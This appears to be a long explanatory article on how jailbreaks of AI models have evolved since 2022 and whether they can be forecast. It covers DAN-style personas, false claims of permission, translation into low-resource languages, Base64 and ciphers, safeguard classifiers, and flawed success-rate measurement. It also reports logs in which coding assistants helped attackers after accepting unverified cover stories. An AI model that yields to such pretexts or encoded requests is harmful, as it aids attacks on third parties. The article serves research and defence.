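# How jailbreak attacks on AI models have changed since 2022, and whether the next changes can be predicted

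## What a jailbreak is and what predicting one would mean

A jailbreak is a user-written input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The word comes from iPhone owners, who used it for removing Apple's limits on what the phone could run. People began using it for language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users started sharing prompts that got round its refusals. Jailbreaks have since become a field of research, and *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), reviews 272 studies of attacks, defences and ways of testing them, in a collection last updated in May 2026. Developers worry about jailbreaks because a model that can explain chemistry and write software can also help someone make a poison or break into a network. If developers knew which kind of attack was coming,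 they could train the model to resist it before release.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of writing and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting what comes next. The network learns grammar, facts and programming, as well as whatever the writing contained about explosives or fraud, but it is not taught to refuse requests.

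Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer trains the model further on examples of such requests paired with refusals, and usually adds rounds of training that favour the answers people or other models score highly. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the basic step with a harmless subject. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained on questions paired with refusals, and afterwards they declined about 95% of school maths problems. The best attacks got them to answer again with little or no loss of accuracy. Training of this sort mostly changes when a model answers and removes little of what it knows, so a jailbreak can recover that knowledge.

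Companies put further layers of defence around the trained model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second survey under the same abbreviation, sorts defences by where they act. Some screen the prompt before the model reads it. Others add safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that an operator places ahead of every conversation), retrain the model, intervene while it is generating, or check the finished answer. The screening is usually done by a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model, or a detector reading the main model's internal activity, that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Xu and colleagues tested one such detector on two small models against 13 attacks, and it cut the success of 11 of them by at least 96%. It did much worse against translated requests and against an attack spread over several turns of conversation. They add that detectors of this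 kind still need testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

Blocking more attacks is easy if the model is allowed to become less useful. Hong and colleagues tested a crude output filter, built on lists of phrases, that cut the average success rate of attacks on six commercial models from 26.5% to 2.7%. It also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by about 61 percentage points.

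The outermost layer is account monitoring, in which providers look for patterns of abuse and suspend or ban the people behind them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left out commercial models partly because harmful queries so often led to account suspensions. A ban comes too late to stop the answer that led to it, but it makes trial and error harder.

### What counts as a jailbreak

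Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the safety-trained model would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and sends the result, *T*(*P*), to the model. The transformation can be anything from a cover story to a cipher. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge decides that the response fulfils the original request *P*. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works on a single question.

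Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although the two often appear together. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is typically the victim. Hong and colleagues attribute prompt injection to models following instructions regardless of their source. A model could refuse every harmful request from its users and still forward their private files because of instructions planted in a web page.

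Altering a model's weights (its parameters) is also different from jailbreaking it. Someone who has a copy of the model can retrain it until it no longer refuses, and then needs no clever prompt. Xu and colleagues exclude this from their definition of a jailbreak by assuming that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model, that is, train it further. An attacker may still read the weights to calculate a prompt that works, and that prompt counts as a jailbreak because it is an input.

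### Why success rates mislead

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under that attack. Xu and colleagues examined 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys, 20 of which rated attacks by this number alone.

An invented example shows how much it can vary. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, and each attempt at a request has a one in ten chance of getting a real answer. Half of the real answers contain mistakes that make them useless. The tester can use a perfect judge, or a faulty one that recognises 90% of real answers but mistakes 20% of refusals and evasions for answers.

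| What the tester counts | Working | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One try, perfect judge, answer must be usable | 0.1 × 0.5 | 5% |
| One try, perfect judge | 0.1 | 10% |
| One try, faulty judge | (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) | 27% |
| Ten tries, perfect judge, one hit is enough | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65% |
| Ten tries, faulty judge, one hit is enough | 1 − 0.73¹⁰ | 96% |

The model and the attack are the same in every row.

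Published results vary just as much. The judge is nearly always another AI model, since people are too slow and costly to read thousands of answers. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) scored one attack using three judge models with the same instructions and got success rates from 6% to 88%. One common, simpler check counts an answer as a success unless it starts with a stock refusal phrase. Davis and colleagues describe a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead wrote a warning to parents, which the check scored as a jailbreak.

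The judge's verdict also depends on which prompt it sees. Hong and colleagues had the same judge score one set of saved answers twice. It marked 83–94% of the answers harmful when it saw the attacker's rewritten prompt, depending on which model had helped write the attack, but only 3–18% when it saw the original request. They had no human labels to check which result was more accurate. Xu and colleagues say in their definition that the judge should see the original request, but they use the rewritten one in their formula for the success rate.

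The record of one judge, a classifier released with the HarmBench set of test requests, suggests that a judge's accuracy varies from test to test. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured 90% accuracy against human labels, on data that the classifier's makers had assembled to validate it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 82%. Schwinn and colleagues found 45% on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's, where chance would give 50%. Their human labellers read only answers that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. But published success rates count those flagged answers. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms on one small model, the attack that had looked strongest fell to last place.

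The correction they used multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. This doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge missed, and a judge can miss many. In the tests reported in *JailMeter* (2026), a popular grading method called StrongREJECT caught only 26% of successful attacks. Precision also depends on how common success is. For the faulty judge in the table, it rises from one in three when the true rate is 10% to about four in five when the true rate is 50%, so a precision measured on one set of answers may not apply to another.

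The test requests can also distort the results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 "harmful" requests that models had answered 31–52% of the time with no attack. Many were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of the policy it was supposed to break. A low rate can also mislead. Ministral-8B, a small model in Hong and colleagues' tests, answered 55% of harmful requests put plainly but only 25% on average under attack, partly because it could not understand disguised versions that a more capable model would have understood.

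Reported success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that had reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack was allowed 392 tries per request, while the rival was allowed one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova's team also sent unaltered harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge.

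Small tests make this worse because they can miss rare failures, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses. Red-teaming is attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. If a tester tries 100 requests once each and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made a few hundred tries would very likely succeed at least once.

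Even when a jailbreak gets a real answer, the answer may be useless. Nikolić and colleagues call the loss of accuracy under attack the "jailbreak tax": a model that solves 80% of problems normally and 40% when jailbroken has a tax of 50%. Some of the attacks they tried barely reduced accuracy, while the worst removed 92% of a model's accuracy in maths. These losses gave defenders some reassurance, but they may be smaller in stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, their employer, and found an average loss of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6. They used multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from helping a person through a long project.

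Attack success rates from different years can be compared only if the requests, the judge and the number of tries were at least roughly alike. Otherwise, a drop from 90% in 2023 to 40% in 2026 would not show that models became safer.

### What a forecast could be about

Someone who wants to predict jailbreaks could predict which attack family will come next, or when it will arrive. A family is a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness. Predicting the date requires deciding whether a family arrives when it is first used or when the first paper on it appears. For example, Xu and colleagues list "DAN" under 2024, the year of the study they cite for it, although ChatGPT users were already sharing this persona in late 2022.

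A forecast of how well an attack will work should fix the judge, the requests and the number of tries in advance, because the success rate depends on all three. The fix delay is the time from the first known use or publication of an attack to the deployment of a defence that stops it. It is hard to tell whether a defence has stopped an attack, since many defences have worked only until somebody designed an attack for them. The resources an attack needs can be measured in money, hours of work or computation, and they differ enormously between attacks. On a single Llama model, Xu and colleagues measured averages from about 900 to 444,000 tokens (fragments of text).

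A prediction deserves credit if someone made it before the event, it was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was more accurate than a simple guess. "Attackers will find new jailbreaks" doesn't qualify because it is too vague to be proved wrong.

The simplest prediction is that the next jailbreak will be a variant of a known type, and it is hard to beat. Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attacks into seven types and give a year for each attack. Six of the seven types had appeared by the end of 2023, and the simple prediction would have been right for 24 of the 25 attacks dated 2024 or 2025. The exception was the first attack to work by making many small random changes to the text. This count somewhat overstates how well the prediction would have done, because Xu and colleagues defined their types afterwards, with all the attacks in view, and left out changes to the model itself. Even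 so, a useful forecast has to do better, either by naming the exception in advance or by estimating the date, strength, delay or cost more accurately than someone who assumes next year will look like this one.

The main shifts, by the date each began:

- **Late 2022:** handwritten personas and pretexts, which wrap the request in a role or a story.
- **Mid-2023:** languages, ciphers and images that safety training had not covered.
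- **July 2023:** attacks that an algorithm or another AI model finds by searching.
- **October 2023:** changes to the model itself, above all to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.
- **2024:** longer inputs, longer conversations and more attempts.
- **2024:** prompt injection against agents, models that browse, read files and act for a user.
- **2025:** attacks on safeguard classifiers, at a rising cost to the attacker.

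## From late 2022: handwritten personas and pretexts

The first jailbreaks were short pieces of fiction. ChatGPT refused some requests when it answered as itself, so users asked it to answer as a character who had no rules. People were trading such prompts from the day ChatGPT was released, 30 November 2022. The best known, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, appeared on Reddit that December. Its creator, an electrical engineering student, told Business Insider that the idea came from seeing many other people's "evil" versions of the chatbot on a ChatGPT forum. ChatGPT would normally decline to give an opinion of Hitler, but The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) reported that, as DAN, it said its thoughts on him were "complex and multifaceted".

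On 4 February 2023, another Reddit user posted DAN 5.0, which added a game. According to Know Your Meme, the prompt gave ChatGPT 35 tokens, took away four each time it answered out of character, and threatened it with death if it ran out. DAN 6.0 and a simpler variant called SAM soon followed, and Vice reported that users produced a new version each time OpenAI adjusted the model to stop them. Personas work because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an emphatic enough role can make the model follow a harmful instruction instead of refusing it.

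Most of this early jailbreaking was a hobby. Alex Albert ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted prompts up or down. He told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game.

### The "Do Anything Now" study

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of these prompts. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, using three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. Three people then sorted a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show how many of the original labels were wrong.

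The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts stayed active for more than 100 days. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, depending on the month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and the largest of these was FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues noticed that users had begun to package a prompt with a model and release the pair as a ready-made service. Members of one Discord community asked one another not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and that type of prompt took 142 days to reach Reddit. Although the collection is broad, its first DAN prompt dates from 8 January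 2023, some weeks after DAN appeared.

To see how long prompts lasted, Shen and colleagues grouped those with similar wording and found 131 clusters. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days. The less popular prompts worked nearly as well on GPT-3.5. A sample of them succeeded 64% of the time, against 69% for prompts from the large clusters, though Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

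These rates come from a test in which Shen and colleagues combined five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tries. A reply counted only if it answered the question, so an explanation of what a botnet is did not count as instructions for building one.

| Model (developer) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
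|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the 13 areas included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which GPT-3.5 discussed 78–97% of the time with no jailbreak at all. Including these areas in the average obscures most of the jailbreaks' effect. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the questions put plainly, 52% with an average jailbreak prompt and all of them with the best. Jailbreaks slightly lowered the rate on lobbying, partly because the personas interfered with the requests. For example, a character written for sexual role-play refused a request for campaign emails as outside its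 job.

The prompts also worked on models they had not been written for. Most of the prompts on FlowGPT were written for GPT-3.5, but the best prompt for each of the other five models succeeded at least 91% of the time. In mid-2023, a user with one good persona could expect to get past the safety training of most chatbots.

### How OpenAI's fix worked, and how it failed

Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the version of 6 November. The best prompt's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 47.7%. The rate for questions asked without a jailbreak barely changed, so OpenAI had made the model better at resisting the prompts without making it stricter about the questions themselves.

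The new version seemed to react to the jailbreak prompt itself, whatever question it contained. When Shen and colleagues put a harmless sum, 1 + 1, inside one of the blocked prompts, the model refused to answer that too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard was sensitive to wording, and rephrasing the prompts or adding typing errors raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original score. The average prompt's success rate recovered less, reaching 39% at most.

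The November version came out 302 days after DAN first appeared in Shen and colleagues' data. That is a long delay for a fix to the most famous jailbreak, and the fix was only partial. Press accounts from early 2023, however, describe OpenAI patching DAN within weeks. The accounts probably differ because Shen and colleagues tested frozen versions sold to developers, while OpenAI could change the public ChatGPT site at any time. Their data support this explanation, since the last close variant of DAN dates from 11 October, nearly a month before the November version came out, which suggests that users had already given up on it.

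Separate filters did little better. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks a finished answer, cut the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by nine percentage points, and two other companies' products cut it by three and two points. The filters had little effect partly because most of the jailbreak prompts closely resembled ordinary requests to play a character in a game.

### What attackers type now

Attackers use personas to get the model to pretend, and pretexts to present a request as legitimate, usually with a claim about who the user is. The fullest public record of pretexts in criminal use is Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026). Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, studied prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' machines. Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI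 chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed these files through their own security mistakes.

Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission for what they were asking, and the model went ahead. Many said that they owned the equipment. Others said they were playing capture-the-flag (a hacking contest on practice targets) or working on a bug bounty (in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws). Some split the work into harmless-looking pieces or described it in bland terms, but Talos found no ciphers or elaborate encoding.

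In one set of logs, a man running a bulk-mail operation wanted to send "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the people on the list had never signed up. When he said they were former users of his site, the model accepted this without checking and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also supplied an innocent explanation he had not offered for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

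Refusals often came too late. A novice who said he was testing the defences of his home network got a working tool for flooding servers with traffic. The model began to object only as it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

Attackers still use the old personas. A Russian-speaking fraudster saved a standing instruction in an assistant's memory to drop ethical refusals and treat every target as approved in advance. This worked much like DAN, except that nobody had to paste it in again. A Spanish-speaking attacker built an agent with the identity of "Alex, a black-hat pentester" (a pentester, or penetration tester, is paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses). The first model still refused, so the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual restrictions, which did the work.

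Talos does not say how many logs it had, how many attackers they came from, or what share of requests the models refused, so "most of the time" is the analysts' impression and cannot be converted into an attack success rate. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* features another technique from the same findings, and without counts we cannot tell which was more common. The dozen or so published cases are also uneven. One consists of 64 sessions and another of two very long ones, while in a third Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files and tools but no conversation.

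It is also unclear how many of these cases were jailbreaks. One set of files apparently belonged to an honest bug hunter with a real contract, and in several others Talos could not tell whether the user had permission. If a user did have permission, the model gave help it was supposed to give. The models were inconsistent about how much proof of permission they required. One asked a user for a bug bounty page or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems. In another user's logs, the AI refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it helped with password attacks after a short assurance like "my own server".

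### What the companies see

AI companies see misuse through the accounts they investigate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the best-known case, which the company detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group was well funded and professionally run, but it still relied on a cover story. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. The security company Sysdig has separately observed attackers presenting their requests as capture-the-flag exercises or research into known software flaws.

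The largest count of real misuse doesn't show how often pretexts made it possible. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify by what the attackers wanted done. About 69% of the attackers used the model to develop tools, mostly malware, and 80% misused Claude Code. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The study doesn't count pretexts because its categories come from a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which was not designed to record what a hacker tells a chatbot.

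Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and are not typical. Such company reports have some of the same bias as research papers. They are unlikely to include a user who typed "I own this server" and got a simple script.

### Published attacks and attacks in use

Researchers need a new attack to publish, while an attacker needs one that works, preferably with little effort. Suppose that a false claim of permission takes a minute to type and succeeds one time in five, while a technique from a paper takes five hours to set up and succeeds nine times in ten. The false claim would take about five minutes per success on average, as long as the provider didn't ban the account first. An attacker would choose the technique only if the claim had stopped working or the job was large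 enough to justify the setup time.

Jailbreak research has moved away from the prompts people actually use. In 2023, Shen and colleagues were studying those prompts directly. By March 2024, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) had catalogued existing jailbreak prompts, observed 92 people writing their own, and used the results to build a prototype that wrote them automatically. Researchers have since produced many attacks that are more technical, but the people in the Talos logs of 2026 were still making up cover stories by hand.

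Research publications and attackers' behavior need separate forecasts. The best simple prediction for attackers is that they will keep using whatever method is easiest until someone blocks it. A forecast in early 2023 that criminals would still be using plain-language cover stories in 2026 would have been right, while one extrapolated from the research literature would have predicted far more ciphers and computer-generated prompts than Talos found.

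False claims of permission are worth watching for because they are harder to train away than DAN was. Honest users don't need DAN for their jobs, but a real penetration tester has to tell the model that the test is authorised. Biasini made this point to Axios, and in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* said it was hard to see a path forward. One answer is to stop relying on the user's word. Anthropic now sends some of the riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make through a Cyber Verification Program, as Guru and colleagues describe, so that defenders can keep working.

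If checks like this spread, lying will get harder, and attackers will probably move to the next easiest method. Some already use uncensored models, as the attacker behind "Alex" did, or other people's accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Verification also can't establish what a person intends. An attacker in the same report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted, and might well have passed a check for genuine bug hunters.

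### Are these only the careless attackers?

Talos could read the logs only because the attackers had left them exposed, which a careful attacker would not have done. The logs may therefore show what amateurs do, while careful attackers use much better jailbreaks.

This is partly right, and further analysis of the same logs can't correct for it. But people who are careless with files can still be skilled. The logs included capable operators as well as beginners, and Talos found little or no sign of refusals with Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran whole break-ins without human help. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who exposed several passwords and the address of one of his own servers, yet his stolen credentials were used in most of the confirmed breaches linked to him. The Chinese espionage group is stronger evidence because Anthropic caught it by monitoring its own service, not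 through a leaked log. A state-backed group could presumably have used a more sophisticated method, but it used a pretext.

Anthropic can only report the attackers it catches, though. Someone who jailbroke a model, left no logs and escaped the company's notice would be missing from every source described here. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such people there are.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from hacking, and the objection has more force in other areas. Penetration testers make alarming requests every day, so a false claim to be one is plausible. Few people have an everyday reason to want help with a nerve agent. The cases are also weak evidence about the best-protected models. Of the misuse in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found only one case on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. That case was illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on the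 first one's answers. The other attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

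## From mid-2023: languages, ciphers and images that safety training had not covered

By the summer of 2023, users had found many prompts that got past refusals, but there was little explanation of why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that researchers still start from. One explains the personas and pretexts that people were already using, and the other suggested where new jailbreaks would come from.

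### Two causes

Wei and colleagues call the first cause competing objectives. As with DAN, the attacker writes a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the model's training to follow instructions or predict text. The researchers tested this with 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 answered 22% of them when told to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, but only 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. It answered 25% when the prompt forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and none when the prompt reversed those rules. Extra text alone was not enough, so the instructions had to make a refusal awkward to write.

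The conflict is part of the training itself. In the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 was based, the developer adjusts the model to raise a score of roughly this form:

score = reward − *a* × drift + *b* × text prediction

The reward is high for answers that people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Drift is how far the model's output is from an earlier version's, and text prediction is how well the model still predicts ordinary writing. The last two terms stop the model from losing what it learned in pretraining. They also limit the safety training, because learning to refuse where ordinary text would almost never contain a refusal lowers the score. A larger model trained on the same score has the same conflict between safety training and these two terms.

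The second cause is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training never included. Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests written in Base64, compared with 3% in plain English, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%, compared with none. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests because it could seldom read them, and about 91% of its replies were unclear.

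If this is right, attackers can probably exploit any skill that a model learns in pretraining but that safety training doesn't cover. A model should at first respond to a new kind of input with nonsense because it can't understand it, then answer once it can, and start to refuse once the developer extends safety training to inputs of that kind. Making the model larger can take it from nonsense to answers, but doesn't by itself teach it to refuse. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, which GPT-4 could not, and people could check this later. They also warned that a filter less capable than the model it protects would miss whatever it couldn't read.

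Training a model against one known attack did little to stop others. AIM, the most popular persona on Jailbreak Chat, worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Yet for every request, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model.

Wei and colleagues could not see the companies' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their explanation a hypothesis.

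### Translation as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues had listed translation as a possible attack, and three months later, in October 2023, two groups tested it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, creating a collection called MultiJail that became a common test. Both groups sorted languages by how much text is available for training, with "low-resource" meaning that little is available.

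| Model and test | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 520 requests, average language | 1.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4, 520 requests, any of four languages | – | 11.0% | 21.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4, 315 requests, average language | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, 315 requests, any of three languages | – | 5.7% | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5, 315 requests, average language | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |

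In both studies, attack success rates across languages followed the order that mismatched generalization predicts. Yong and colleagues reported a 79% success rate, but they counted a request as answered if any of four low-resource languages worked, which gives the attacker four tries. The most effective single language, Zulu, worked for 53% of requests.

The studies' estimates of how weak GPT-4 was in low-resource languages differ, in large part because they put different languages in that group. Deng and colleagues used Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while Yong and colleagues used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and counted Bengali as medium-resource. For Bengali, the two results for GPT-4 were nearly the same, 12.7% and 13.3%, even though the requests, translators and judges all differed.

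GPT-4's poor understanding of some languages protected it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor understanding of Base64 had. It answered only 29% of the requests in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, but it seldom refused. About two-thirds of its replies in each language were unclear, often because it named the language or translated the text instead of acting on it. If OpenAI had improved GPT-4's Guarani without adding safety training in Guarani, the attacks would probably have succeeded more often.

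Deng and colleagues also combined the translated requests with the AIM persona, written in English. GPT-4's rate rose to 28% in English and an average of 41% in the other nine languages, and the language tier now made little difference. Translating the persona as well reduced GPT-3.5's rate from 81% to 59%. Deng and colleagues suggest this was because the model no longer fully understood the instructions.

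Attackers needed little money and no knowledge of the language they used. Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters, and machine translations worked about as well on GPT-3.5 as translations by native speakers (11.2% against 10.2%).

### Ciphers, images and sound

Developers can quickly block attacks that use a single encoding. When Yong and colleagues tried the Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it worked on 0.2% of their requests. Wei and colleagues had measured 34% on a different set of requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added a safeguard. Wei and colleagues had shown OpenAI their preliminary results before publishing in July, so OpenAI may have added it before the paper came out.

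But there are far too many codes for developers to block one at a time. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yuan and colleagues used ciphers to get past GPT-4's safeguards. Wei and colleagues had the models come up with their own ways to disguise requests. Claude chose Base64, and GPT-4 chose Spanish with numbers in place of similar-looking letters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether combining techniques gets past a model that resists each one alone.

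Models that read images have further skills that safety training on text may not cover. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on such models, attributes the jailbreaks to the same two causes. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that attackers can exploit uneven protection between images and text by splitting a request across the two. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites a Korean benchmark on which prompts tied to Korean culture succeeded more often than generic ones, especially when they included images.

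By the same reasoning, a model that understands spoken requests may need safety training on them, and the Forum wants multilingual tests to cover audio as well as text and images. But nearly all measurements of the language gap since 2023 have used written text, so they provide little evidence about audio or images.

### How developers can extend the coverage

The most direct defence is to add the missing languages to the safety training, which Deng and colleagues tried in the same October 2023 paper. They made 50 English examples, 30% harmful requests and the rest ordinary ones, had GPT-3.5 translate them into nine languages, and fine-tuned the model on all 500 versions. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the AIM persona added, the rate fell only from 81% to 60%, which makes sense if the persona works mainly through competing objectives. Raising the share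 of safety examples made the model safer but less useful. Researchers are still looking for cheaper ways to produce such data, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses templates.

Another defence is to translate a request into English and filter the translation. The grading method in the MultiJail study suggests that this could work. Deng and colleagues translated the models' answers into English before judging them, and in a pilot GPT-4's verdicts on the translations agreed closely with people's. But translation can remove the harmful meaning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a MultiJail prompt in which hot-wiring a car had become warming one. Such a translation would contain nothing for a filter to block.

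A method from 2025, *English as Defense Proxy*, tries to use the safety knowledge a model already has in English. Whether this can work well depends on where the failure occurs. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models use a shared internal mechanism to refuse in different languages but separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that the model does represent the harm but then fails to act on it. If that is right, developers might be able to connect existing English safety training to other languages without collecting much new data.

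Developers can also train safeguard classifiers on translated and disguised text, so that they detect harmful requests that the model can understand in those forms. Anthropic did this in early 2025, training classifiers partly on translated examples and on examples rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. Work on smaller languages is more recent. *AfriGuard*, which deals with refusal in African languages, appeared in October 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it or both, so testers need to check the model and the classifiers separately.

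### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute came closest to repeating the 2023 experiments. They ran MultiJail on 13 mostly recent models and got unsafe rates of 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The table gives the low-resource rate minus the high-resource rate for eight of those models. The two rows for 2023 use Deng and colleagues' results, regrouped to count English as a high-resource language, as Lee and colleagues do.

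| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023 test) | +11.5 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023 test) | +7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

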